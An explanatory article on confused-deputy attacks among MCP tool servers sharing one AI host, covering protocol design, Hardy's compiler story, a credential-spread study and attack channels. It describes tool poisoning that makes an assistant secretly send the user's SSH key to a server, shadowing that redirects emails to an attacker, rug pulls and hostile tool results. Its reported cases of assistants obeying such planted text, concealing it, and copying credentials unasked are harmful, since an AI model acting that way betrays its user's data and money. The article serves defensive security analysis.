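# Confused deputy attacks and data theft between tool servers that share one AI client

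## Tool servers, AI clients and the confused deputy

Users can connect an AI assistant to tool servers, which are programs that offer it tools and data. Suppose someone connects a server from their bank, which can list transactions and make payments, and a free weather server that a stranger wrote and posted online. The assistant reads text from both servers together before it decides what to do, so text from the weather server can lead it to use the bank's tools for the stranger, even to steal from the user. The bank's server receives an ordinary request carrying the customer's own permission. Security researchers have long called a program in this position a confused deputy, meaning one that is tricked into using its legitimate authority for someone who lacks that authority.

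The usual way to make such connections is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for the messages that an AI application and a tool server exchange. Anthropic released it as open source on 25 November 2024, writing in *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* that every new data source had needed its own custom connector. David Soria Parra had proposed the idea to Justin Spahr-Summers that summer, and the two built it in a few months. In December 2025 the project moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, a vendor-neutral body under the Linux Foundation.

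MCP has grown very fast. Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026), in *Two Years of MCP Builders*, report more than 700 million downloads of MCP's programming libraries in the 30 days to 23 November 2026, up from over 90 million in the same month a year earlier. Automated build systems download the same library repeatedly, so downloads are a poor guide to the number of people involved. Actual use has also grown. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reports that ChatGPT users made 98 times as many MCP tool calls in August 2026 as in January, a figure that shows growth but not the number of calls. According to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), the connector directory for its Claude assistant listed over 950 MCP servers in July, and millions of people used them every day.

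### Hosts, clients and servers

MCP divides the work among a host, clients and tool servers. The host is the application the user runs, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Visual Studio Code. It holds the conversation, calls the AI model and connects to tool servers. For each server, the host creates a client, a component inside the application that talks only to that server. For example, Visual Studio Code creates one client when it connects to the server of Sentry, an error-tracking service, and a second when it connects to a server that reads local files. A tool server may run on the user's own machine, as the file server does, or on the internet, as Sentry's does.

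People often use "AI client" to mean the whole application, as Anthropic's launch announcement did. In the specification, the whole application is the host, and a client is only the part of it that holds one connection.

The assistant that the user sees is the model and the host working together. The model only produces text, some of which requests the use of a tool, and the host carries out those requests. Under Model Context Protocol's *Architecture*, the host also decides which connections to permit, enforces security policy, obtains the user's consent and gathers context from all its clients. The protocol covers only the exchange of context and leaves each application to decide how its model uses that context. MCP can therefore specify the messages between the weather client and the weather server in great detail while providing little guidance on what happens when the same model receives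 both the weather server's text and the bank's tools.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose a user asks for the weather in New York. The host's weather client has already sent the server a `tools/list` request, and the server has replied with a list of its tools. In the example in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a page of the current specification, the list has one entry. It consists of a name (`get_weather`), a description ("Get current weather information for a location") and a schema, which is a formal statement of the inputs the tool accepts. Here the schema specifies one string, a city name or zip code. The server's author writes the whole entry. The schema limits what the model may send to the tool, but the description is free prose meant to tell the model what the tool does and when to use it.

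The bank client has done the same with the bank's server. The host merges the lists into a single registry that the model can read, as Model Context Protocol (2026) describes. The model's context, which is all the text it reads when deciding what to do next, now contains both servers' descriptions, the user's question and any standing instructions from the host. Hosts with many servers can load descriptions as needed, which changes when a description arrives but not who wrote it.

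Next, the model reads the context, chooses a tool and writes a call, here the name `get_weather` and the argument "New York". MCP tools are designed to be "model-controlled", so the user doesn't have to name a tool or even know that one exists. The host intercepts the call, works out which server the tool belongs to, and has the matching client send it as a `tools/call` request. The specification recommends, but doesn't require, that a person be able to refuse the call at this point.

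The server looks up the weather and returns a result, in the example a short text giving 72°F and partly cloudy skies. The host adds that text to the conversation and runs the model again. The model may then answer the user or call another tool without further input from the user. This lets assistants handle jobs with several steps, like checking a forecast and then paying for a tennis court if it looks dry. It also means that a result from one server is part of the input the model uses to decide whether to call a tool on another server.

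Tool results, like tool descriptions, can contain any text. A server can declare a schema for its output, and the client should then check results against it, but a schema that specifies a string accepts any string. A server can also notify the host that its tools have changed, and the host then fetches the new list and updates what the model reads, possibly in the middle of a conversation.

The model's tool call contains a tool name and some arguments, but no proof of permission. For a remote server, the client attaches the credentials (typically an access token that the user granted when setting up the connection) separately, outside the model's output. The model can therefore make a bank call by naming the tool, without holding the bank token.

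### The compiler at Tymshare

Programs that use one party's permission to act on a name supplied by another have long caused trouble. The standard account is Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, a three-page article from October 1988. Hardy, then senior architect at Key Logic, tells what he describes as a nearly true story from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, which sold time on its computers to many customers at once. One of the programs they shared was a compiler, which translates source code into a form the machine can run. A user who ran it could also name a file, and the compiler would write debugging output there.

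Hardy's colleagues wanted statistics on which features of the programming language people used, so they had the compiler record these in a file called (SYSX)STAT, in the directory SYSX. They gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to the files in that directory. The same directory held the billing records, in (SYSX)BILL. A user learned that name and supplied it as the file for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which found that the compiler had the right to write in SYSX, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

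Hardy considers the obvious repairs and finds that none of them works. The compiler could refuse to write outside the user's own directory, but users have good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse to write to SYSX, but that name didn't exist when the output code was written, and someone with proper access to the directory might want a file there. It could refuse to write to (SYSX)BILL in particular, but that wasn't the only sensitive file, and somebody would have to revise the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The code was correct when its programmers wrote it. It became wrong when somebody added the licence, and a reader of the code alone would not have found the mistake.

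Hardy says the compiler "serves two masters". It had some authority from the user who ran it and some from its licence, but it could not specify which one to use for a particular write. Tymshare's first real fix was a new system call that let a program switch between two authorities, so the compiler could ask to open the debugging file using only the user's authority. A request for (SYSX)BILL would then fail, as it should. But some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and some kinds of authority had nothing to do with files. The last time Hardy wrote out the rule for whether a program could open a file, it contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

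### Ambient authority and capabilities

The general name for what went wrong is ambient authority, which *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) defines as authority "that is exercised, but not selected, by its user". The paper compares it to doors without keys, which open if they find the person in front of them worthy. Unix file permissions work this way. When a program asks to open a file by name, the system checks the account the program runs under. The program never presents a particular permission for a particular purpose, so the file name can come from one party and the permission from another, and the system combines them only at the moment of access.

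A capability is a reference that both identifies a resource and carries the permission to use it. In Hardy's solution, the compiler holds a capability for the statistics file, and a user who wants debugging output passes the compiler a capability for the output file. The compiler uses the first to write statistics and the second to write debugging output. A user with no right to write to the billing file has no capability for it to pass, and so can't direct the debugging output there. The compiler doesn't need file names or a list of forbidden ones.

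Miller and colleagues argue that removing ambient authority makes it possible to write a deputy that outsiders can't confuse, but a careless programmer can still write a vulnerable one. For example, a program might hold separate keys but try each key in turn until one works, which leaves it as vulnerable as the compiler was. In their account, a deputy stays safe by keeping each authority tied to the purpose for which it received it.

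MCP tool calls rely on ambient authority, since the model supplies a name and the client supplies the permission. Under the specification, a server that has to remember something between calls, such as a shopping basket, should give the model an identifier to repeat in later calls. For servers that authenticate their callers, the guidance is that "a handle is a name, not a capability", so the server should check the caller's permission every time. This stops one customer from emptying another's basket. It does not help in the weather-and-bank case, because there the caller is the right customer and the check passes.

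### The assistant as deputy

Hardy's story carries over to the assistant fairly directly.

| | Tymshare's compiler | The assistant |
|---|---|---|
| The deputy | The compiler | The model, with the host that carries out its calls |
| The authority it misuses | Its licence to write in SYSX | The user's access to the bank |
| Why it has that authority | To record statistics | To do the user's banking |
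| Who supplies the misleading name | The person running the compiler | The weather server, through text in the context |
| Who loses | The company | The user |

The last two rows obscure a difference in who the attacker is. At Tymshare, the person who ran the compiler also misdirected it. With an assistant, the person running the program is the victim, and the attacker is a third party who can only supply text. The hat-switching fix therefore fails. Falling back on the invoker's authority was safe for the compiler, but with an assistant it gives the attacker the authority they want.

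(MCP's own documents, among them Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), also use "confused deputy" for a separate flaw in the login flows of proxy servers, through which an attacker with a stolen authorization code can get an access token without the user's consent.)

A bigger difference, which makes the assistant's case harder, is that a language model has no fixed procedure as the compiler did. It works out what to do from the text in its context, so text from the weather server can mislead it about the whole task, including the goal, which tools to use, what input to give them and in what order to use them. Tymshare's attacker controlled only a file name. Whatever the attacker typed, the compiler still compiled and wrote debugging output, and no file name could have made it mail the billing records to a competitor.

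Capabilities alone wouldn't prevent this. An assistant might have one well-designed capability for reading the bank account and another for sending email. If something in the context leads the model to treat emailing a statement to a certain address as the user's request, it will explicitly select the right capability for each step, without using any ambient authority. Miller and colleagues rely on the tie between an authority and its purpose, but for the model that tie exists largely as words in the context, where the attacker can also write.

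This kind of attack is called prompt injection. The model reads material containing instructions and follows them as if the user had given them. Willison (2022) proposed the term on 12 September 2022, in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, in response to examples that Riley Goodside had posted the day before. Goodside had asked GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, to translate some text into French. The text contained an order to ignore the translation request and output a different sentence. The model followed that order, even when the request warned that the text might contain one. Willison traced the problem to developers joining their own instructions and somebody else's text into one string.

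Willison chose the name "prompt injection" for its likeness to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a field such as a username and the database runs them. Programmers prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data separately, so the database never treats the data as a command. Willison at first hoped that language models might also get separate inputs for instructions and data. In April 2023 he added a note that this was looking extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the models' current architecture.

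In Goodside's examples the user supplied the hostile text. A poisoned weather report is an indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker never touches the system and only writes something that it will later process. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 post by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the stock example of a job applicant who hides an instruction to approve the application inside a CV, knowing that a model will screen it. David C argues that the comparison with SQL injection has become dangerous because it suggests that a similar fix exists. A database engine handles commands and data differently, but a language model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the tokens so far. Developers try to add a distinction between instructions and data by training the model or marking up the text.

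David C therefore prefers to think of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". He expects that engineers can only make the confusion rarer and less harmful in language models, whereas they can fix an ordinary confused deputy, as Hardy's capabilities fixed the compiler. The argument is based on how the models work, so it supports the view that a model can't guarantee to resist injected instructions, but it doesn't show how often a given model will follow them. David C advises putting the main safeguards in ordinary code outside the model, where they limit what the system can do whatever the model has read. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, he suggests, it may be a poor use for a language model.

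## Why a shared context connects servers that the protocol keeps apart

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is designed to keep servers apart. One of the four design principles on its architecture page is that servers should not be able to read the whole conversation or "see into" other servers. Each server should receive only the information it needs. The host keeps the full conversation history, controls any interaction between servers, and enforces the boundaries.

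The principle holds for the connections. Each client talks only to its own server, so the weather server can't send a message to the bank's server or read its replies, and it never handles the bank token. The July 2026 revision of the specification tightened this slightly. According to the Model Context Protocol's list of changes, a client that has registered with one company's login service must not reuse those credentials with another's. The revision also deprecates an exception that let a server use a feature called sampling to ask the host to run the model for it and include context from "allServers", though the host could refuse.

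But the host also gathers context from all its clients. Although the principle limits what a server can read, the model reads text from all the servers and can write anything it reads from one into a call to another.

### How the host assembles the context

The host starts assembling the model's context before the user types anything. *MCP-in-SoS* (2026), a risk assessment of open-source MCP servers, describes hosts that put every tool's name and description into the model's context or its system prompt, which holds the application developer's standing instructions. Text written by a stranger can therefore appear right beside the developer's own instructions.

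The Model Context Protocol's guidance for client developers is that loading every tool definition at the start is reasonable when there are only a handful of tools. With hundreds, the definitions can fill most of the context before the model reaches the user's message. In the guidance's example, the definitions take up about 150,000 tokens when all are loaded and about 2,000 when the host loads only those the task requires. To load only those, the host still fetches every server's tool list, but it gives the model a search tool and adds a full definition only when the model looks for it. Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code, works this way by default, and GitHub describes the same design for its Copilot CLI.

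Loading tool definitions on demand shrinks the shared text but doesn't separate it by server. Claude Code still loads every tool name at the start of a session, along with each server's "instructions", a free-text field that the server's author writes. Claude Code cuts this field off at 2 KB, which leaves room for about 300 words from every connected server, even those the user doesn't need in that session.

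Tool results accumulate in the shared context because the host resends the whole conversation to the model after each call. A weather report that the model read on its first pass is still there on its tenth, unless the host has trimmed or summarised the conversation. A single result can also be long; Claude Code's default limit is 25,000 tokens.

The user who asked for a tennis court if Saturday looks dry wants the weather report to affect the payment. So the model can't simply ignore one server's text when it calls another server's tool. It has to judge which influences the user would accept, and a weather report that includes a new account number for the tennis club reaches the model the same way as one that only forecasts sunshine.

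### Why labels don't separate the sources

Hosts label the text they send to the model. Each message has a role, such as "user" or "tool", and Claude Code includes each server's name in the names of that server's tools. The model can usually identify which server a result came from.

Provenance labels, which record the source of each piece of text, protect the user only if something checks them before a call goes out. Here only the model reads the labels, which it processes as tokens like any other text. David C says marking has some effect, since Microsoft researchers found that setting off the data sections of a prompt made injection harder.

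Role labels also apply only to whole messages. When the model summarises a weather report and a bank statement in one reply, the reply is labelled as the model's, and no record shows which sentence came from which source. If the model then calls one of the bank's tools based on that reply, the bank's server receives a tool name, some arguments and an access token, usually with the name and version of the calling application. The server can identify the application but has no information about what the model had read.

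The July revision standardises trace identifiers. As Model Context Protocol (2026) explains in its release candidate notes, an operator can use them to follow one call from the host through the client and server to whatever the server calls next. The trace shows the order of calls, which would be useful after a theft, but not which passage in the context prompted the model to make them.

Even a perfect record of which server supplied each piece of text would not always show who wrote it, because servers often deliver text written by someone else. For example, a trustworthy mail server returns messages from strangers, and the record would list the mail server as their source.

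### Counting the paths

If any text in the context can influence any call, then every server has a path to every other server. With *n* servers there are *n*(*n* − 1) such paths, or 2 for two servers, 20 for five and 90 for ten. Each direction counts separately because it carries different things. To steal a bank balance this way, an attacker needs the path from the weather server to the bank to carry instructions or false facts, and the path back to carry account data that the model has put into the arguments of a weather call.

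Connecting a new server to a host that already has *n* servers adds 2*n* paths between servers, one in each direction for each existing server. The second server therefore adds 2 paths and the tenth adds 18, but the user sees only one new connection each time.

One hostile server can attack the other *n* − 1 servers without contacting them. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, points out that the malicious server never calls the trusted tool in such an attack. The malicious server's text stays in the context until the user asks for something that involves the trusted tool, and the assistant then makes the call.

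The formula counts routes but doesn't estimate the probability that an attack along one of them succeeds. It also wrongly treats all routes as equal. For example, an attacker can send very little stolen data through a tool that accepts only the name of a time zone, although the text that tool returns can steer the model as well as any other tool's output.

### Data that moves without an attacker

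*MCPHunt* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether data would travel along these paths without an attacker or any hostile text. The test used eight ordinary, trustworthy MCP servers: files, the version-control system git, a memory store, a database, web fetching, a clock, a command line and a browser. The researchers planted fake credentials in the format of real ones, such as API keys (the passwords programs use with online services), and then gave the assistant routine office and programming work. A run counted as a spread if the assistant read a planted string and later wrote it elsewhere. String matching needs no human judgement, so the positives are easy to trust.

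Of the set's 147 tasks, 108 take the assistant near credentials, with 12 for each of nine kinds of data path (such as browser to local storage or configuration file to script). Another 27 use wording that doesn't direct it towards anything sensitive, and 12 are harmless controls. Li and colleagues ran the tasks in up to seven versions of the workspace, which gave 723 recorded runs for each of five models, or 3,615 in all.

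Some tasks can't be done without spreading credentials. If the user writes "copy everything" and the folder contains a password, an assistant that follows the instruction copies the password. GPT-5.4 did so in 81% of such runs, and it's hard to call that a failure. Li and colleagues therefore base their main measure, the "policy-violating" rate, on tasks that asked for something like a summary, report or script, where the assistant could have left the credentials out. They fixed the classification before running anything. Two outsiders who later applied the same rules agreed on 138 of the 147 tasks.

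| Model | Spread, all tasks | Spread the task didn't require | Read through one server, written through another | Task completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 20.2% | 11.5% | 10.6% | 85.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 23.3% | 13.5% | 13.2% | 78.8% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 36.4% | 27.1% | 21.4% | 77.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 40.8% | 36.5% | 18.3% | 71.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 45.2% | 41.3% | 22.2% | 92.2% |

The headline range of 11.5% to 41.3% includes credentials that moved from one file to another through the same server. The cross-server column, calculated from the paper's counts, is a closer measure of whether the servers are really separate. It ranges from about 11% to 22%, but it includes tasks that told the model to copy the credentials. The column for spread that the task didn't require uses 288 runs per model, and the other columns use 387.

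How often credentials spread depended more on the path the data took than on the AI model. With GPT-5.4, they spread in 74.4% of runs that went from the browser to local storage, in 2.6% of runs that turned files into documentation, and in none of the runs where the assistant came across secrets while doing something else. On the browser path, the rate was at least 66.7% for every model. In a regression on the tasks where copying was avoidable, the kind of path alone accounted for 62.2% of the full regression model's explanatory gain, and the AI model alone for 32.0%.

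In one run, the user gave GPT-5.4 an ordinary task, which was to make sure a database was in sync with the team directory. The directory was a web page that listed people's API keys next to their names. The model read the page through the browser server, looked up the database's structure, and wrote two of the keys into it. Li and colleagues suspect that web pages are worse than databases because a database query can leave out the column with the keys, while the model receives a page whole and has to filter out the secrets itself. They didn't test that explanation, but it fits the numbers.

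The particular fake credentials don't seem to be the cause. On the same 108 tasks with a different set of credentials, GPT-5.4's rate was 20.4% instead of 25.9%, a difference that could be due to chance.

I would put more weight on the existence of the flow than on its size.

The tasks are synthetic, and each model tried each combination of task and workspace only once. Exact matching also misses paraphrases. When an AI judge reread 150 runs that the detector had passed as clean, it flagged 12, mostly for naming a secret's type or location. The DeepSeek runs date from late April 2026, and stronger models have come out since. The most important limitation is that the destinations were mostly local files, databases and commands, and the test had no email or cloud-storage server. The figures therefore measure how readily data moves between tools and are weak evidence of how often it reaches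 an outsider.

### What warnings and a guard achieved

Li and colleagues then tried adding instructions to the system prompt at three levels of detail. A general reminder about privacy cut GPT-5.4's rate of policy violations from 13.9% to 8.1%. Rules that named the kinds of secret to remove cut it to 1.4%. An explanation of how data crosses boundaries, with examples of safe reports, cut it to 0.3%, and the assistant still completed about 80% of its tasks, as before.

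Other models improved less. On one version of the workspace, the most detailed prompt cut the total rate, including copying that the task required, from 24.3% to 1.9% for GPT-5.4, from 47.2% to 12.0% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and from 50.9% to 26.9% for MiniMax-M2.7. The general reminder had no effect on DeepSeek. These prompts also work by adding text to the shared context. The tests had no attacker, so the prompts did not have to compete with hostile text, and the 0.3% can't be used to estimate safety under attack.

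A guard outside the model doesn't depend on the model following instructions. Li and colleagues tested a taint guard, which records sensitive values as they come in and blocks or redacts them when the assistant tries to write them somewhere. They tested it only on DeepSeek-V4-Flash and the browser path, with 39 pairs of guarded and unguarded runs on the same day. The guard reduced the rate of unsafe writes from 79.5% to 51.3%, with a 95% confidence interval for the drop of 10.8 to 48.8 percentage points. Task completion hardly changed.

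About half the guarded runs still leaked. In a larger comparison on the same model, credentials leaked in 40.1% of runs without the guard and 4.7% with it, but the two sets of runs were three months apart and 345 of the 387 pairs had different task wording. All the remaining leaks were on the browser path, where credentials also came in through the web-fetching server, which the guard didn't monitor. Li and colleagues have withdrawn an earlier, stronger claim that a simulated guard stopped every unsafe write for four of the five models, because they found nothing in their code or data that reproduces it.

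### What the stateless revision changes

The July 2026 revision made MCP "stateless", but only the server starts fresh with each tool call. Previously, a client and a server opened with a handshake, and the server could issue a session identifier that the client attached to every later request. Now each request carries everything the server needs to interpret it. The Model Context Protocol proposal for the change describes what it removes as "a session state between the client and server".

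The host still keeps the conversation, which was never part of that session, and sends it to the model on every pass. *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026) gives evidence that conversations had little to do with sessions even under the old rules. ChatGPT opened a new session for every tool call, yet its users still had continuous conversations. Most desktop applications kept one session from launch to exit, across all the conversations in between. In an automated survey of 1,000 open-source MCP servers, 90% made no reference to the session identifier in their own code. Since each session joined one client to one server, removing sessions neither opens nor closes a path between two servers.

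The revision slightly changes what the context contains. The model now repeats handles, such as a shopping basket's identifier, from call to call, so they are part of the conversation, whereas a session identifier travelled in a header that the model never saw. Alexander acknowledges that handles will end up in chat logs and in the prompts of other agents. That matters most for a server with no login, where anyone who holds the handle can use it. Alexander recommends making such handles unguessable and short-lived, but only the short lifetime helps if the model copies a handle into a call to another server.

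Another change helps slightly. A server is no longer allowed to add tools as a side effect of a call, so the host can see the full list earlier. The list can still change when the server's author releases a new version.

### The case for sharing

MCP is meant for combining servers. Its design principles call for servers to be "highly composable" as well as isolated, and *Where Does MCP Security End* (2026) describes the protocol as designed with multi-server workflows in mind and often deployed that way. MCP's own example is a request to find all the error logs from the past hour and file a ticket for each distinct error. One server has the logs and another has the tickets. If nothing could pass between them, the user would have to copy and paste the errors into the tickets.

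The model doesn't have to read the logs for a job like this. In what developers call code mode, it writes a short script that the host runs in a sandbox. The script sends the log entries to the ticketing server, and only a one-line summary enters the context. A log entry that the model never reads can't influence it, but the data still passes from one server to the other, now without the model seeing it. The Model Context Protocol therefore advises the host to treat one server's results as untrusted input to the next and to review these calls as it would any others. When a job needs the model's judgement about what the first server returned, as many do, the text still has to enter the context.

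That leaves the host to tell wanted combinations from unwanted ones. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a survey of MCP security, describes the host as the policy enforcement point, which stops a call such as "Delete File" until the user or a rule approves it. This kind of check covers one call at a time. In the database run, the assistant needed permission both to read the team directory and to update the database, and each action was fine on its own. The problem was the information it carried from the directory to the database.

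A user who connects a logging server, a ticketing server, a bank and a weather service to one host probably wants log entries to reach the ticketing server. Connecting all four also opens eleven other one-way paths between them, which the user may have no use for.

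## How a low-trust server gives the assistant instructions

To use one of those unwanted paths, the stranger who wrote the weather server must get text into the model's context. MCP gives a server four main ways to do that.

| Channel | What the server sends | When the model reads it | What the user typically sees | Must someone use the hostile server first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool definitions | Names, descriptions and parameter schemas | Once the host loads the definition, often before the user types | A tool name, perhaps a short description | No |
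| Tool results | Text, images, data and error messages | On the next pass after a call, and on later passes | Often a simplified summary | Yes, the model must call its tool |
| Prompt templates | Ready-made messages | When the user picks the template | The name of a command | Yes, the user must pick it |
| Sampling | Messages for a separate run of the model | During that run | The request, if the host displays it | Yes, usually through a tool call |

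### Tool descriptions and parameter schemas

An attacker can hide instructions in a tool definition, which then reaches the model the way any other tool definition does. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a typical attack in which the client stores the definition without checking it.

A server can give the assistant instructions by putting them in a tool's description. Luca Beurer-Kellner and Marc Fischer named this "tool poisoning" in *MCP Security Notification*, published on 1 April 2025 by their company, Invariant Labs, which makes security tools for AI agents. They connected Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, to a server with a tool that added two numbers and also took a free-text note. In the tool's description, they told the model to fill the note with the contents of two files, gave an invented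 technical reason, and told it not to mention the files in its reply. One file was Cursor's list of connected servers, which often holds their credentials. The other was the user's SSH key, which logs the user in to other computers. When the user asked for a sum, the assistant read both files and sent their contents to the server with the two numbers.

Cursor asked the user to approve the call, but the dialog showed only a summarised tool name, and even the expanded view hid the part of the input that contained the key. The current specification recommends that hosts show users a tool's inputs before a call, partly to prevent leaks of this kind, but doesn't require this. Reading the tool's description carefully may not help either, because an attacker can write instructions in zero-width characters, which a human reviewer can't see but the model still reads (*MCPThreatHive*, 2026).

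The parameter schema can also contain hostile text, since each parameter can have its own free-text description. *Les Dissonances* (Li, Liao and Cui, 2025), a study of hostile tools in AI agents, describes a tool that was presented as a location format checker but also tried to get the user's current address. In one version, the tool's main description asked for the address. In another, the main description was harmless and the request was in the schema, under a parameter named "location". A third version had no written request, just an extra parameter whose name meant the user's current location. GPT-4o, the OpenAI model behind the test assistant, generally supplied the information. Someone who checked only the main descriptions would have found a problem only in the first version.

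The specification requires clients to treat the annotations in a tool definition, which are optional hints about the tool's behaviour, as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The page that sets this rule has no equivalent for descriptions, although the model relies on them to choose tools. According to Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2025), existing deployments treat descriptions as trusted metadata.

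*MCP-ITP* (2026) notes that older injection texts, written for tool results, work far less often in tool descriptions. This is probably because a result arrives in the middle of a task, when the model is deciding what to do next, while a description has to influence how the model handles a request that the attacker can't foresee.

### Shadowing another server's tool

In the adding-tool demonstration, the model had to call the hostile tool, because the attack sent the stolen files out through one of that tool's parameters. In tool shadowing, one server's text changes how the assistant uses another server's tool, so the model doesn't have to call the hostile tool.

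For this demonstration, Invariant Labs connected Cursor to a trusted server that could send email and a hostile server that again offered a tool for adding numbers. The adding tool's description contained a false claim that the tool affected the email tool, and that all messages had to go to an address belonging to the attacker, with the intended recipient named in the body. It also included an instruction for the model not to mention this. When the user asked the assistant to email a named person, it sent the message to the attacker, even though nobody had asked it to add anything. The change was visible only in the arguments of the email call.

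The mail server in this case received an authorised request from its own user, as the bank would. The demonstration shows that one server can redirect another's tool, but it covers a single host in spring 2025 and gives no success rate. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) later tested shadowing in *MCPXKIT*, a toolkit that catalogues 31 attacks on MCP systems. Shadowing worked in eight of ten attempts on a weather tool and seven of ten on a web-fetching tool.

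Shadowing should be harder on hosts that load tool definitions on demand. The adding tool's description would enter the context only if the model's search for an email tool returned it, so the attacker would have to write a description that also matched such searches. If the host still loads every server's "instructions" field at the start, as Claude Code does, the attacker could put the shadowing text there instead.

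### Definitions that change after approval

Some hosts ask the user to approve a server's tools at installation, but the server can change the tools' descriptions later, which Invariant Labs calls a rug pull. Package indexes such as Python's PyPI have a similar problem, since an author can attract users with a harmless package and then release a malicious version. An attacker who combines a rug pull with shadowing can redirect the email tool while the user's activity log shows only calls to trusted tools. Invariant recommends that clients pin the version the user approved.

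MCP gives a server's author considerable control over when a client sees new tool descriptions. Under the July 2026 revision, the server sets how long a client may keep its copy of the tool list, which is five minutes in the specification's example. The protocol also doesn't tie a description to a fixed version or to a fingerprint of its contents, so a server that passed an audit can behave differently afterwards, as *MCPThreatHive* points out.

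The same revision forbids a server from varying its tool list between connections, but a hostile server can break that rule. A server can also legitimately show different tools to callers with different permissions. An auditor using a test account may therefore see a different list from the one a customer's assistant receives.

Sometimes the published code doesn't contain the hostile description. Li, Liao and Cui found this in LangChain, a framework for building AI agents, which lets a developer create tools at startup from names and descriptions held on a remote server. They wrote a tool whose published description offered to tidy up addresses for searches on Yelp, the business review site. Assistants usually ignored it. Once the tool fetched a more forceful description from the researchers' server, assistants called it just before each Yelp search. Anyone who inspected the code would have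 read only the first description.

### Two servers, one tool name

Tool names have to be distinct only within a server, so a mail server and a hostile server can both offer a tool called `send_email`. The naming rules in Model Context Protocol (2025), the November revision, included no advice on clashes between servers. The current text recommends that hosts tell such tools apart, for example by adding a server identifier to the front of each name. It also warns against using the name a server gives itself as that identifier, because two servers can choose the same name, and an attacker could give the hostile server the mail server's name.

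Prefixes on tool names help the host send each call to the right server, but the model still has to choose between similar tools, and it chooses largely by their descriptions. Guo and colleagues tested hostile tools whose descriptions claimed that the legitimate version was out of date. Across four legitimate tools, with ten attempts on each, the assistant switched to the hostile tool in 80% to 100% of runs. Describing the hostile tool as the best option worked in 50% to 90% of runs. Because these tests measured the effect of the claims, prefixes alone would probably not have prevented the switch.

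### Tool results

A tool result can include text, images, audio, links to other material and embedded documents. It can also be an error message, which is particularly useful to an attacker. The specification recommends passing a tool's errors to the model so that it can correct its input and try again, so models have good reason to follow the advice in an error message. Guo and colleagues describe a weather tool that returns an error and tells the model to verify the user's identity with another tool. Instructions in tool results worked in nine of their ten attempts, compared with eight of ten for instructions hidden in web pages. Guo and colleagues suggest that models treat tool results as feedback the system has already checked. A difference of one attempt is too small to support that explanation, though it may still be true.

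*MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) calls a server that works this way a "puppet server". It returns content that steers the assistant towards a more privileged tool, which causes the harm. The test framework counts an attack as successful only if it can trace the whole sequence, from the server's registration through the tool calls to a violation, such as an email sent to the wrong person. It also tests instructions carried by an image, which enter the context when the assistant processes it.

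A hostile result can do harm without containing an instruction. The tennis club's false account number would be enough to misdirect the payment, because the user has already asked the assistant to make it.

### Prompt templates

A server can also offer prompt templates, which are requests the server has written for the user to start, typically with a slash command such as one for reviewing code. Model Context Protocol's *Prompts* (2026) explains that it calls them "user-controlled" because the user decides when to use them, not because the user writes them.

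When the user picks the command, the host requests the template's text, and the server returns one or more messages, each marked with the role "user" or "assistant". In the specification's example, a request to review some code is marked as coming from the user. A hostile server can therefore send the model text labelled as the user's, whereas tool results are labelled as tool results. It can also make up an earlier assistant reply, for example one that agrees to a plan.

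The attacker has to wait for the user to choose the command, and a host could display the text before sending it. Some hosts also don't offer templates. Every client that Guo and colleagues considered in 2025 supported tools, but Cursor and some others supported neither templates nor resources (the data that a server exposes for reading). They gave this as the reason attacks had concentrated on tools.

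### Sampling

In sampling, a server has the host run the model for it, so the server's author doesn't need an account with an AI company. Model Context Protocol's *Sampling* lets the server supply the messages and suggest a system prompt, though the client may change or ignore that prompt. The server can also define tools for that one run and carry out the tool calls itself.

The run is separate from the user's conversation, and the specification advises against keeping its messages from one request to the next. A hostile server's text therefore doesn't normally remain to influence a later bank call. The greater danger is that the model's answer can leak data to the server that requested it. If the host grants the weather server's request to include context from all connected servers, the model can read the bank's data while writing that answer.

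Under the July 2026 revision, a server can ask for sampling only while answering a request from the client, so it can no longer start a run unprompted. The specification recommends that hosts let the user refuse the request, read and edit the server's messages, and see the model's answer before the server does. These steps do little for a user who approves everything without reading it.

The revision also deprecates sampling, mainly because of low adoption and complexity, according to Model Context Protocol's proposal for the change. Model Context Protocol describes sampling as the most security-sensitive of the three features it is retiring, because it opens a route for prompt injection and data theft. Sampling will stay in the specification for at least twelve months after the revision's release. The official Python library still supports it, with a warning to developers, according to Model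 Context Protocol's *Deprecated features* page for the library's users.

### Tools that offer to help

An attacker can also get the assistant to use a hostile tool by making the tool look useful, which is the main subject of *Les Dissonances*. The attacker picks a popular tool and writes another that claims to prepare its input or check its output, so the assistant calls the hostile tool just before or just after the popular one. Li, Liao and Cui call this hijacking. The hostile tool can then collect data from the task ("harvesting") or corrupt the other tool's results ("polluting").

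In one of their examples, a LangChain tool that finds financial news expects a stock ticker, such as AAPL for Apple, and an added tool claims to convert company names into tickers. The assistant called the converter before fetching the news, although GPT-4o could supply the tickers without it. Whoever runs the converter learns which company the user is interested in and can choose which company's news comes back. In one test run, an assistant looking up Netflix's share price got Nike's ticker from the hostile tool.

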